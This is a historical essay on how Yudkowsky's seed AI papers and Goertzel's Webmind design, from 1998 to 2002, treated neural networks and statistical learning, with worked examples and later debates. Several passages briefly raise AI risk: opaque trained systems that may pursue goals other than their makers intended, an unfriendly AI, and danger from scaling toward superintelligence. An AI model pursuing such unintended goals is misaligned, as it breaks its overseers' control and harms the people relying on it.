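# Neural networks and statistical learning in early designs for general AI, 1998–2002

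## The designs, their authors and the methods they set aside

Between 1998 and 2002, a few people outside mainstream AI research published designs for a machine with general intelligence, meaning a program that could take on any subject. Each design covered a whole mind, while most AI research of the time covered one task, such as playing chess or making medical diagnoses. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known designs, in a series of long papers about software that would rewrite itself. Ben Goertzel founded a company to build another, Webmind. Both men knew about neural networks, probability theory and machine learning, but neither made them central to his designs.

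Trained neural networks have since taken over much of the field. Wang (2007) dates the change to 2012 in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that its author still updates. This raises the question of whether the two designers overlooked something obvious or had decent reasons at the time to set them aside.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI papers

On September 7, 1998, Yudkowsky posted a temporary version of the first blueprint, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), to a futurists' mailing list. It ran to 210 kilobytes and was about half finished. It grew out of an argument with Max More, a philosopher who doubted that an AI of human ability would quickly turn into something far beyond it. Yudkowsky tried to write down the properties of an AI that would affect the answer, and realised that they needed a page to themselves. In a companion page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky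 replied to More that the machine would probably get stuck at the point where it had to understand its own architecture, but that once past that point it would improve very fast and overtake human beings before it stopped. Yudkowsky conceded at least twice that More could be right.

In November 1999 Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. Each redesign makes it better at the next one, until it runs out of hardware or becomes clever enough to invent nanotechnology.

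Yudkowsky thought the closest existing thing to a seed AI was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) ranks it above every other AI program. The plan was to finish a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, and Yudkowsky expected this to take an enormous amount of original programming. He did not think a few simple principles would be enough, even with either a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge.

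A rewritten version, Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), followed on May 18. It was 180 kilobytes long, and Yudkowsky told the list that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. Two months later the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded as a non-profit, and Yudkowsky became a research fellow there. He had earlier counted on open-source volunteers and a whole new industry, but the plan was now for a private research team to design the seed AI.

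By August 2001 the paper to read was "General Intelligence and Seed AI", or GISAI. Yudkowsky's *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) gives the intended order of work, in which learning comes late. Programmers would first get the parts working separately, then get the parts to produce one "choreographed" thought, with every step planned in advance. They would write the first symbols by hand, such as one for "three billiard balls". Later they would delete the symbol for "three" and see whether the system could form the billiard-ball symbol without it. Yudkowsky expected that it would be extremely difficult for the system to form a symbol for "number" unaided.

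On April 21, 2002, Yudkowsky announced a 382-kilobyte draft of a book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). It describes a mind in five levels, from code up to deliberation. Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing the book under the title *Real AI*, and Springer published it as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). (Wang dates it to 2006, but the copyright page has 2007.) The printed chapter probably presents what Yudkowsky thought in 2002, since its abstract closely matches the draft's, with "Section" in place of "Part".

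### Webmind and Novamente

Goertzel was an academic who had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science and written four books on the psynet model, which describes the mind as a network of agents that act on one another and recognise patterns in one another. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) describes trying to turn this theory into software. A 1994 prototype mostly made the computer run out of memory. He started again in Java in April 1997, after moving back to the United States to start a company with Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst.

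The company was first called Intelligenesis and later became Webmind Inc. It received seed money early in 1998, enough for about three months, and the founders planned to cover costs by using parts of the unfinished engine to predict financial markets. In a press release, Intelligenesis (1999) reported a staff of more than 50. At one point the company had 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil.

The earliest version of the design relied partly on algorithms resembling neural networks, which imitated the spread of electricity in the brain. As the project moved into 1999, the team drew increasingly on simulated evolution and on NARS, a reasoning system that Wang had brought to the company, and less on the brain. Version 0.5, at the start of 2001, was the first with all the modules running together. It had hundreds of interacting parameters to tune and ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to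 teach it anything.

Webmind Inc. closed on April 2, 2001. Its managers had scheduled the engine for completion in mid-2002, according to the notice in which the company warned of bankruptcy. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) still hoped that month for a first version within 9 to 24 months if money came, and for the system to be able to rewrite its own source code a couple of years after that. A different system, Novamente, came next. Goertzel's curriculum vitae (Goertzel, 2021) lists him as chief executive and chief scientist of Novamente LLC from 2001 to 2011. He and Pennachin described the new design in the same Springer volume as Yudkowsky's chapter.

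Yudkowsky's blueprints were essays, whereas Goertzel's Webmind was over 750,000 lines of Java. Goertzel had therefore at least run some version of the methods he moved away from, which is a reason to give his opinions of them more weight.

Both thought of themselves as nearly alone. Goertzel quoted with approval an estimate by Peter Voss, another independent designer, that 80% of people in AI do not believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, Voss estimated, 80% think it impossible or very distant; 80% of those remaining work on narrow projects anyway; and 80% of those still left have the wrong conceptual framework. That leaves 0.16% of the field on the right track. Voss cited no survey, but his figures give a fair idea of how these designers regarded their academic colleagues.

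### The methods

A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection that carried it, adds up the products, and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, usually by a procedure called backpropagation, so programmers do not choose them.

The smallest example of backpropagation has two weights in a chain. An input of 1 passes through weight *a* to a middle unit and then through weight *b* to the output, so the output is 1 × *a* × *b*. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the output is 0.5, and if the correct output is 1, the error is 0.5. Each weight changes in proportion to the error and to its own influence on the output. The influence of *b* is the signal arriving at it, which is 0.5. The influence of *a* is the value of *b*, which is 1, because *a* affects the output only through *b*. With a step size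 of 0.4, *b* rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 and *a* rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2. The new output is 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77, which is closer to 1. The method gets its name because the calculation runs from the output back towards the input. Working networks repeat the correction over many examples. They also apply a nonlinear function at each middle unit, because otherwise several layers could do no more than one.

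Bayesian inference means revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. The formula is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence. Suppose 20% of someone's mail is spam, and the word "prize" occurs in 50% of spam and 5% of other mail. Spam containing the word makes up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all mail, and other mail containing it makes up 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%. The probability that a message containing "prize" is spam is therefore 10/14, or about 71%.

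Statistical learning is the wider practice of fitting a model to data and judging it by its errors on data it has not seen. A program that simply stores ten messages labeled as spam or not will get all ten right when tested on them, but it has to guess on ten new messages and gets perhaps five right. A cruder program that flags any message containing "prize" might get eight right both times, which makes it the better spam filter. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and use it for testing. The methods overlap, since a neural network is one kind of model that a statistician might fit, and Bayes' rule offers one way of fitting it.

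The choice of methods reflected an old dispute between symbolic AI and connectionism. Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements and reasons with rules. Lenat's later project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down all of common sense in formal logic. Connectionism holds that networks of simple units explain thought best. In such a network, the knowledge that birds fly is spread across many weights rather than stored as a single sentence. Connectionists complained that symbolic programs failed on any case nobody had written a rule for. Their opponents answered that networks had trouble with structure, such as the difference between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which logic handles easily.

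Yudkowsky gave neural networks a small role but did not side with symbolic AI. In April 2001 a reader asked which side of a closely related divide the seed AI paper was on. In *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, Yudkowsky (2001) answered the question of symbolic or connectionist with "a resounding 'No'". Yudkowsky thought this false choice had helped to cripple the field, and that the symbols in a classical program were mere placeholders with no concepts behind them. The alternative already appears in a fragment of the 1998 text, which discusses computer models of human vision. Yudkowsky wrote that the layers between raw image and meaning extracted features in an orderly series, "using a lot of computer code", and were neither random nor made of high-level symbols.

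### Four roles for a method

Calling a method marginal in one of these blueprints can mean four different things.

1. The author rejected it, as useless or harmful. Yudkowsky's 2002 draft treats semantic networks, which are diagrams of labelled links between ideas, as "poisonous to AI research". (The trade reporter John Rogers had it from Goertzel's company that Webmind would turn its data into a semantic network, so one designer's poison was another's raw material.)
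2. The author kept it as a fallback, to use only if a preferred way of doing the job failed. A programmer who cannot work out how to write a face recogniser by hand might train a network to do it.
3. The author used it as a component, with a regular job inside a larger system. In Webmind, agents resembling neural networks looked for loose associations, and the associations guided the reasoning.
4. The author adopted it as a standard of good reasoning. One can hold that a mind ought to change its beliefs as Bayes' rule prescribes, and still build that mind out of rules of thumb that only approximate the rule.

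Each case contrasts with a design in which people write a learning procedure and training supplies nearly all of the ability. Some methods, especially Bayes' rule, can have two of these roles at once.

The distinction matters when judging the designers by what came later. The success of trained networks counts heavily against someone who rejected them. Someone who kept them as a fallback ranked them too low, and someone who used them as a component may have been wrong only about its size. Their success is hardly evidence for or against a standard of good reasoning.

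### What survives

The 1998 and 2000 versions of *Coding a Transhuman AI* may survive only in pieces. The pieces from 1998 are the announcement with its table of contents, the companion page that quotes and summarises the paper, and passages copied into mailing-list posts. Yudkowsky's 1999 post *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* preserves the fragment on vision. The pieces from 2000 are the announcement, a short notice that Yudkowsky wrote for the Foresight Institute's website, and posts explaining single ideas, such as his *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), on a kind of sense organ for program code. GISAI survives in full in the Internet Archive. Also available in full are the 2002 draft, *The Plan to Singularity* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a June 2001 companion work on how to make a general AI benevolent.

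One 1998 heading in the table of contents, "Grounding (vs. symbols and stochastics)", suggests that Yudkowsky was already arguing against both logic and statistics, but a heading is thin evidence and doesn't give his argument. His posts are better evidence, though he wrote them quickly, in answer to particular people, while the paper kept changing. The paper had reached version 2.2 by April 2001, and a remark about that version is weak evidence for what the 1998 text contained.

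Goertzel's two long essays on Webmind date from April 2001, when the company he founded had just failed and he was looking for money to continue. He is candid about money, speed and wasted effort, but he had a strong incentive to overstate how close the machine was to being finished.

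## Why neural networks were called a last resort

In the 1998 version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky advised using neural networks only as a last resort. The passage seems to be lost, but he repeated the advice on the mailing list three days after announcing the paper. He also spent much of that week arguing about neural networks with Emmanuel Charpentier, a list member. Ten years later he returned to the subject in a series of blog posts, and since 2023 people have argued over whether those posts amount to a failed prediction.

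A lot of the argument runs together claims that are quite separate:

1. A program does not become intelligent by having neurons in common with the brain.
2. A trained network is too hard to understand, and therefore too hard to improve.
3. Neural networks will not work.

Someone can hold any one of these views and reject the others. Yudkowsky's current position, for example, is roughly that networks will work very well and that this is terrible news, because nobody can read them.

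### Flatworms and spreadsheets

Charpentier wrote that the brain is a neural network that recognises patterns, stores data, has emotions, makes mistakes and learns. He doubted that anyone could design a totally different architecture, because even a system of rules associates premises with conclusions.

On September 10, Yudkowsky replied that flatworm brains are neural nets as well, and flatworms do nothing "more complex than running for Congress". He thought human brains use more powerful principles. Charpentier asked whether he was joking, and how many neurons he thought a brain had. The next day, Yudkowsky suggested that calling neurons the foundation of a brain may be like calling silicon atoms the foundation of a spreadsheet.

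A spreadsheet runs on silicon, but you could know everything about silicon without knowing that a spreadsheet updates the total when someone changes a cell. The same chip can also run a chess program. Yudkowsky had already made a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue played by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, and its standard computer architecture explained very little about its play.

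In the artificial networks of the time, people could see association, in which features that occur together become linked. Yudkowsky suggested that association might be a fact about the brain's hardware, while thought was a program running on that hardware and doing something else. For example, he guessed that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, assembled sets of constraints, and he knew of no neural network that did anything similar. He also mentioned proposals that a single neuron is equivalent to a personal computer and that structures inside cells do quantum computing, an idea of Roger Penrose's that few neuroscientists accept. These guesses are weak, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

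In the 2002 draft, Yudkowsky changed the flatworm comparison to an earthworm. He complained about the early hype that neural networks shared the parallel architecture of the human brain, and wrote that their promoters should have claimed, at most, the architecture of an earthworm's brain. In a 2008 post he asked again why people didn't compare their networks to an earthworm, and added that a standard network trained by backpropagation resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

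Flatworms have neurons but lack intelligence, so neurons are not enough for intelligence. This correctly answers the inference that a network of neurons will be intelligent because human brains are intelligent and are networks of neurons. But it is not evidence that the method will fail. In the same way, a sinking steel nail refutes the idea that all steel things float, but it is not evidence that a steel ship will sink.

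The flatworm is a slightly awkward example for Yudkowsky. Its neurons work much like ours, so most of the difference between its brain and ours must lie in how many neurons there are and how they connect. That could encourage an enthusiast for networks, and Charpentier took roughly this view. He granted that the artificial networks of the time were not very human-like, but thought that with many more layers and connections "you can code just about anything".

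The spreadsheet comparison also has a gap. Even if what matters is the program running on the neurons, somebody still has to find that program, and training a network is one way to search for it. Yudkowsky seems to have assumed that this search would find little more than association. He based this on the behavior of the small networks people had built by then. Yet in the same post he warned that the properties of small artificial networks would not necessarily show up as high-level properties of the brain. By the same reasoning, they would not necessarily show up in large artificial networks either.

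Neural networks' resemblance to the brain is some evidence in their favor, because the brain is proof that some arrangement of neurons can be generally intelligent. No one could show as much for logic or hand-written code. But the brain's example doesn't prove that units as simple as artificial neurons would be enough, or that anyone could find the right arrangement by training.

### A design that the machine has to read

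Yudkowsky wrote that people with enhanced brains would simply create AIs, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. Joe Jenkins, another list member, asked whether "design" meant evolving a mind with genetic algorithms, which breed programs by random variation and selection. Yudkowsky said no. He meant that a person should work out by hard thinking "what the brain does and how", and then write a program that does the same. He wrote that neural networks should be a last resort because a mind produced by a genetic algorithm would be no easier to untangle than a natural one.

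Jenkins also asked why anyone would need to untangle the whole mind when they could just work out its interfaces. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted basic improvements, "not just surface links to pocket calculators".

This objection therefore applies to both evolved programs and trained networks, and it concerns what happens after the system works. Yudkowsky did not deny that an evolved mind was possible, and Jenkins had not asked whether it was.

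The chain of two weights from the explanation of backpropagation shows why a trained network is hard to interpret. With an input of 1, the output is *a* × *b*, and the correct output is 1. Both *a* = 0.5 with *b* = 2 and *a* = 4 with *b* = 0.25 give the right answer. Training stops at whichever correct pair it reaches, so nobody can work out what *a* does without also looking at *b*. In a network with a million weights, what each one does can depend on thousands of others. By contrast, a programmer who writes a routine for finding edges in a picture gives it a name and can explain why each line is there.

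For most software this hardly matters. A bank that uses a network to read cheques needs to know how often it misreads them, and can find out by testing it on new ones. A seed AI, however, is supposed to improve its own design. To improve a part deliberately, it needs to know what the part does, think of a better way to do it, and foresee what else will change. If the part is readable code, the AI can put in a faster algorithm and check that the results still match. If the part is a block of weights, the AI can train it further, or swap in another block and see what happens, but it then has no advantage over an outside programmer. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI a sense organ for code, but that organ would reveal little in a table of numbers.

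Yudkowsky's example of how to do things properly was David Marr, whose work on human vision he discussed in the surviving fragment of the 1998 paper. Marr and others had worked out step by step how to get from a flat image to a three-dimensional model. Researchers later found some of the algorithms they had invented in real neurons, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that they were on the right track. When Charpentier asked how anyone could program analogy, Yudkowsky directed him to Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter that solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as what *ijk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. Copycat breaks analogy down into smaller operations, such as grouping letters and describing the bonds between them.

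Vision research and Copycat are fair but discouraging examples of understanding something first and programming it second. By Yudkowsky's own account, the work on vision took "decades of effort", and it covered only part of one sense. Copycat handled only letter strings. Yet a year after giving that account, he was planning to finish an entire mind by 2010 at the latest.

Yudkowsky didn't consider one way around the opacity argument in these posts. An AI that can't interpret its own weights can still read the program that trained them, which is ordinary code and fairly short. The AI could rewrite that program, train a successor and test whether the successor is better. This would be self-improvement with very little self-understanding. It would probably be slower and more wasteful than what he had in mind, but nothing rules it out.

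The AI would lose any assurance about what its successor wants. In his reply to Jenkins, Yudkowsky's stated reason for avoiding opaque methods was that they get in the way of improvement. By 2008 he had a second reason, safety. In a book chapter that year on AI and global risk, he wrote that neural networks are opaque and "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". He wanted a benevolent AI to keep exactly the same goal through many rounds of rewriting itself. Evolved programs were no better for this purpose, since they mostly do what their makers ask under the conditions tested but may also do other things. The workaround does not answer this safety argument, which becomes stronger the better the workaround works.

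Calling neural networks a last resort did not rule them out, even in 1998. Within days of the first announcement, Yudkowsky added a section to the paper called "Pattern-catchers: Neural networks and evolutionary programming". He told the list that evolving processes could supply the AI's intuitions or help it form symbols. He told Charpentier that he had copied the pattern-catchers from the brain and from evolution, and nearly everything else, including symbols, goals and causality, from the mind. So a fallback might also become a regular component. This fits the opacity argument reasonably well, since people can't say how they recognise a face but can still think about other things.

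### Thought "programmed by hand"

Yudkowsky went further in rarely quoted posts from that same week, where he came close to saying that neural networks would fail.

Charpentier had written that artificial networks were very simple yet effective at some tasks, so one could easily predict that many more features would emerge, including memory, analogy, imagination and intuition. Yudkowsky had already told him on September 11 that memory, abstract thought and reasoning about oneself would need deliberate programming and "will not emerge spontaneously". On September 14, in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) defined connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that it has to be "caught in a neural net", and classical AI as the idea that computers think by manipulating meaningful symbols. He called both "flat wrong" and argued that thought had to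 be programmed "BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK".

That claim about what works was mistaken. Language models complete analogies and follow abstract arguments, though nobody wrote routines for either. Charpentier guessed better, though he gave no mechanism or date. Yudkowsky was right that these abilities would take more than connecting a lot of neurons, but he was wrong about where the hard work would go. Researchers spent years finding architectures and training methods that made good use of the data.

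Rejecting both sides was not eccentric in itself, since Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had done it seven years earlier in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* (1991). He blamed scientific education for leading people to expect a simple, compact explanation of everything, including intelligence. (Yudkowsky's later complaint about "physics envy" is similar.) Some researchers hoped connectionism would supply one and others thought only symbols could, but Minsky accepted neither extreme.

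### The posts of 2007 and 2008

People who discuss Yudkowsky's early views of neural networks usually rely on three blog posts.

The earliest, "The 'Outside the Box' Box", dates from October 12, 2007, and is mostly about people who try to be original. Yudkowsky wrote that people outside the field, when asked for a revolutionary idea in AI, will suggest neural networks, "which work just like the human brain". He called this a "cached thought", one that people retrieve ready-made without thinking. He wrote that the idea had been around for three decades and there was "still no general intelligence".

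"Logical or Connectionist AI?" followed on November 17, 2008, with a short history told with some impatience. The perceptron, a neural network from 1957, answered "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs passed a threshold. Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that it could not learn the very simple rule of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on.

The proof is short. When both inputs are off, the sum is 0 and the output must be "no", so the threshold *t* is at least 0. When only one input is on, the output must be "yes", so each weight is greater than *t*. The two weights together are then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

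A middle layer with nonlinear units gets around this limitation, but it needs a training method. By Yudkowsky's count, researchers took 17 years to invent one, backpropagation. Without knowing the history, he would have guessed that it took between five minutes and three days.

Yudkowsky complains in the post that promoters of neural networks left out the calculus and sold them as a rebellion against cold logic, as though these were the only two options and every failure of one counted in favor of the other. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, reposted it for discussion with a summary that described the two as just different designs out of many possible ones. Yudkowsky did not object to backpropagation as mathematics, and wrote that it works well in practice on a wide class of problems.

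Some of Yudkowsky's remarks are in tension with the opacity argument. He wrote that a neural network is more analyzable than a classical program that stores a token such as "Human(Socrates)", because the network does its work on the chip, where he can look at it, while the classical program depends on what the person at the keyboard had in mind. He admired a robot that learned to run in about a minute using a network of around twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and stressed that its builders "knew how that network worked". He also described meeting someone who was impressed that Google had built an Arabic translator with no Arabic speakers on the team. Yudkowsky was not, because as far as he knew the team had used well-understood algorithms, which made their lack of Arabic no more significant than Deep Blue's programmers being poor at chess.

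Google's translator had learned from a huge collection of text. Yudkowsky was content that its makers understood the learning algorithm, even though none of them could have checked what it had learned about Arabic. By that standard, people also understand neural networks, since backpropagation is, in his words, "ridiculously simple". His objection works only if understanding a system means understanding what the training produced, and by that measure the Google team seems no better off than someone with a neural network.

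Yudkowsky wrote "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" three weeks later, on December 7, during a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints it. The post begins with a man without a technical background asking Yudkowsky if he uses neural networks. Yudkowsky answers "emphatically not". The man protests that they are wonderful, because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky tells him that not knowing how your AI works "is not good. It is bad." He argues that even if someone could build an AI that way, they could not predict that anything good would come of it.

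Yudkowsky then lists five ways in which people hope to get AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Program in a very large number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan the brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Evolve an AI with a huge amount of computing power.

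He adds that the belief behind these plans is "not necessarily false". He says that duplicating the brain and evolving an AI will both eventually work, given enough time and resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He doesn't say the same about neural networks on a supercomputer, the plan on the list closest to what the AI companies later did.

His deeper reason is an analogy with flight. It's hard to build a flying machine if you know only that birds somehow fly and don't have the concept of lift. But the Montgolfier brothers built balloons that flew even though they wrongly thought smoke, rather than heat, made them rise. They had seen fabric float above a fire and could build one balloon after another until they had a good one. Deep learning has developed in much the same way. When members of the forum LessWrong revisited the post some years later, in *[SEQ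 RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader objected that "you can build things you don't understand", and that this was routine in machine learning.

Hanson objected that some systems may just be a mass of details, which people can master only by mastering the details. He thought the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them in reasonable time are different questions. The day after the post, he wrote that he had spent a walk asking himself how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. Working out the principles first is a sensible plan if the problem mostly compresses, but if it doesn't, a method that learns detail from data has a large advantage. Hanson also complained that AI researchers wasted their effort on architectures for systems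 that were "starved for content". That complaint has held up well, although Hanson was a fan of Cyc and may have expected people to enter the content by hand.

### Did Yudkowsky predict that networks would fail?

The dispute picked up in November 2023, when Bouchard (2023) compared a passage from "Logical or Connectionist AI?" with a TED talk from that year in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* In the passage, written in 2008, Yudkowsky said that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. In the talk, he said that companies scaling up "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers would at some point produce something smarter than humanity, after perhaps zero to two more breakthroughs. Bouchard could not find where Yudkowsky had explained the change.

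The critics think Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail and was wrong about the most important question in his field. Their best quotation comes from the comments under the 2008 post. A commenter signing as Marvin Minsky had complained that connectionists keep quiet about the patterns their networks can't learn. Yudkowsky answered the technical point and added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." The critics also point to his list of five plans, where he vouched for brain duplication and evolution but left out neural networks. Finally, they cite the general tone of his writing. In the parable *Artificial Addition*, he imagined people who don't understand arithmetic trying to build a machine that can do it. He meant readers to find it silly when one of them proposes training a neural network so that nobody will ever have to know how it adds.

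Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was attacking bad reasons for confidence in neural networks, not predicting that they would fail. Right after mentioning the 30 years of failure, he wrote, "I don't think this particular raw fact licenses any conclusions in particular." In the same post he flatly predicted that classical AI would never yield general intelligence, even on "a computer the size of the moon", but he made no such prediction about neural networks. When the man in the conversation called them wonderful at solving problems, Yudkowsky did not dispute it.

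The defenders' best evidence may be Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risk, which described neural networks and evolutionary programming as techniques that had "grown in power" over decades. His "nightmare scenario" was that mature, powerful methods would combine to yield an unfriendly AI, but nobody could use them to build a friendly one without redoing 30 years of work. He would have had no reason to worry about this if he had been sure that opaque methods would never become powerful.

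Some defenders go further and suggest he may have privately expected networks to succeed, but kept quiet to avoid encouraging dangerous research. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it, and he could have kept quiet without mocking networks in public.

Critics had also cited one person's memory of a Facebook discussion from around 2015 or 2016, in which Yudkowsky supposedly still favored symbolic AI over deep learning. In January 2026 that person found the old comments and added a note to the claim, saying that important details were wrong and that readers should treat it as unreliable.

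The defenders are right that the posts of 2007 and 2008 contain no statement that neural networks will fail. But the posts give a strong impression that their author would not have bet on neural networks. He thought powerful AI would come through a theory of intelligence. The 1998 posts make the defence harder still, because in them he did say that thought would not emerge in a network and that people would have to program it by hand. He could have changed his mind in the ten years between, but the later posts look more like a softened version of the old view than a new one.

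How bad a mistake this was depends on what people could have known at the time. In 2008 even enthusiasts of neural networks had little better to show than contest wins at recognising handwritten digits, and hardly anybody foresaw how soon that would change. Yudkowsky did not foresee it either, but he had been more scornful of neural networks than most.

### AI that its makers grow

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs and not from a deeper understanding of intelligence, and that attempts to understand it "met with years of dead ends and stagnation". This is a large concession, since the plan in 1998 had been to understand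 intelligence first.

They still argue that intelligence can be understood, mainly because it shows regularities and people have already understood some of it. Brains that evolved to chip stone axes went on to design nuclear reactors, which would be strange if every task needed its own principles. Computer scientists also have precise answers to questions that once sounded hopelessly philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. Deep Blue is superhuman only at chess, but it shows that people can understand every part of a machine that outperforms them.

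Yudkowsky and Soares think there might be no short and complete description of how a model like ChatGPT works, because the machinery behind a single behavior could occur in a thousand places at once. They think that scaling such a system up to superintelligence would be "an extremely bad idea". The 1998 posts objected to networks because nobody could improve them, but companies now do so every few months, and the problem has become that nobody knows what they are improving.

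Many people who build these systems agree that they don't understand them. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on looking inside networks. Gao wrote in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Yudkowsky and Soares add that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have admitted something similar.

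Some cognitive scientists call this way of talking mysticism about a mechanism that people know perfectly well. They have a point, because every multiplication in a network can be inspected. But the same was true of the chain with two weights, and *a* = 0.5 still explained nothing on its own. People lack an account of what the weights do that is shorter than the list of weights.

The institute's staff now tend to play down the old preference. One of them, writing in 2025 and speaking only for himself, said that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was never crucial to Yudkowsky's view, because any sufficiently powerful AI would be very hard to make safe. He said that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about which methods would work were wrong, but that growing AIs had, if anything, made the safety problem worse.

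This is a reasonable defence of the warning, since someone can be wrong about how people will build a dangerous machine and still be right that it will be dangerous. It is a weaker defence of the designs, because they were plans for building a mind, and their contents depended on a guess about which methods would work.

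## The argument that a general-purpose learner is not a general intelligence

Yudkowsky had a theory behind his guess about methods, and he set it out in Part I of the 2002 draft. Yudkowsky argued there that people could apply the standard tools of AI, including neural networks, to almost any problem, but that none of these tools was a mind or a replacement for one. The argument goes roughly like this:

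1. Human intelligence consists of many evolved adaptations that depend on one another.
2. Evolution has no bias towards simple, general principles.
3. A mind is therefore a supersystem, with many specialised parts that need each other in order to work.
4. Search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms became popular because each works on its own, with nothing complicated already in place.
5. They are therefore generic tools, which may help in the early stages of building a mind but cannot substitute for one.

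Most of this is plausible, but it doesn't show that programmers have to design a mind's complexity themselves rather than let the machine learn it. The choice of methods depends on whether that is true.

### Why everybody has a whole eye

Suppose that an eye needs five parts: a retina, a lens, a cornea, an iris and an optic nerve. Each part needs its own gene, and 20% of the population carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that a person has a complete eye is then 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

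Yudkowsky used this simplified example to show that complex adaptations have to be nearly universal within a species. The same arithmetic explains why they build up one step at a time. A gene for a lens is useless to anyone who lacks the other four parts. If 20% of people carry each of the other four genes, the lens gene helps only 1 in 625 of those who inherit it, and natural selection will hardly favour it. If everyone has the other four parts, the gene helps everyone who inherits it and can spread.

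Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study the machinery that all people share and amoebas lack, rather than the much smaller differences that make one person a bit cleverer than another. Introspection reveals very little of this machinery. For example, someone who remembers a birthday party can't remember their hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, recording the party.

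Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to a heart. A heart supplies oxygen to the rest of the body and isn't specialised for an external task such as chasing prey. A person can't live without one, so it does more than make the body slightly more efficient. He thought the mind had many parts like this, specialised for internal jobs, and pointed out that anatomists divide the cortex into 52 areas on each side of the brain.

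The calculation about the eye is correct, and if a trait needs many interdependent genes, the whole species will have it. But intelligence could be universal for this reason whether it consists of many different parts or of one complicated learning mechanism, which evolved in many steps and then spread across the cortex in thousands of copies. Similarly, the 52 areas that look different under a microscope could be 52 designs or one design with variations.

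Yudkowsky supported the claim that evolution has no bias towards simplicity by quoting John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They compared studying organisms to reverse engineering a machine full of very different components, where the task is to work out what each one does. Physicists can reasonably prefer the simpler of two theories, but somebody taking apart an unfamiliar machine has less reason to. This is good advice for biologists, but a lack of bias towards simple principles does not imply a bias against them.

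### Physics envy

Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's poor record on what he called physics envy, the search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence. Physicists had repeatedly found short equations behind complicated phenomena, and AI researchers hoped to do the same. They would pick a single feature of the mind, such as parallelism or deduction, and expect everything else to follow. Yudkowsky replied that everyone already knows the bottom layer of an AI is ones and zeroes, and that the difficulty is in arranging them. Similarly, knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell you where to put the atoms.

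Yudkowsky thought physics envy also explained why AI projects borrowed so little from each other. If researchers see each project as a test of the one true principle, they treat a project that falls short as a failed hypothesis and don't reuse its parts. He thought EURISKO's self-improving rules of thumb would be useful in many kinds of programs, if only for tuning their settings, but hardly anyone reused the idea, and apparently even Lenat didn't use it in Cyc.

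Yudkowsky was nearly as wary of people who keep the general plan of the human mind but leave out parts that seem unnecessary. He cited evidence from patients with brain damage that the machinery for recognising faces also helps people become expert at telling apart other things that look alike, so it might be useful even to an AI that will never meet anybody. The founders of AI had left out the senses. Yudkowsky noted that "we tried it and it didn't work" is a weak argument against this, because attempts to build an intelligence without two legs had failed too. He relied instead on a specific theory of what the senses contribute to thought.

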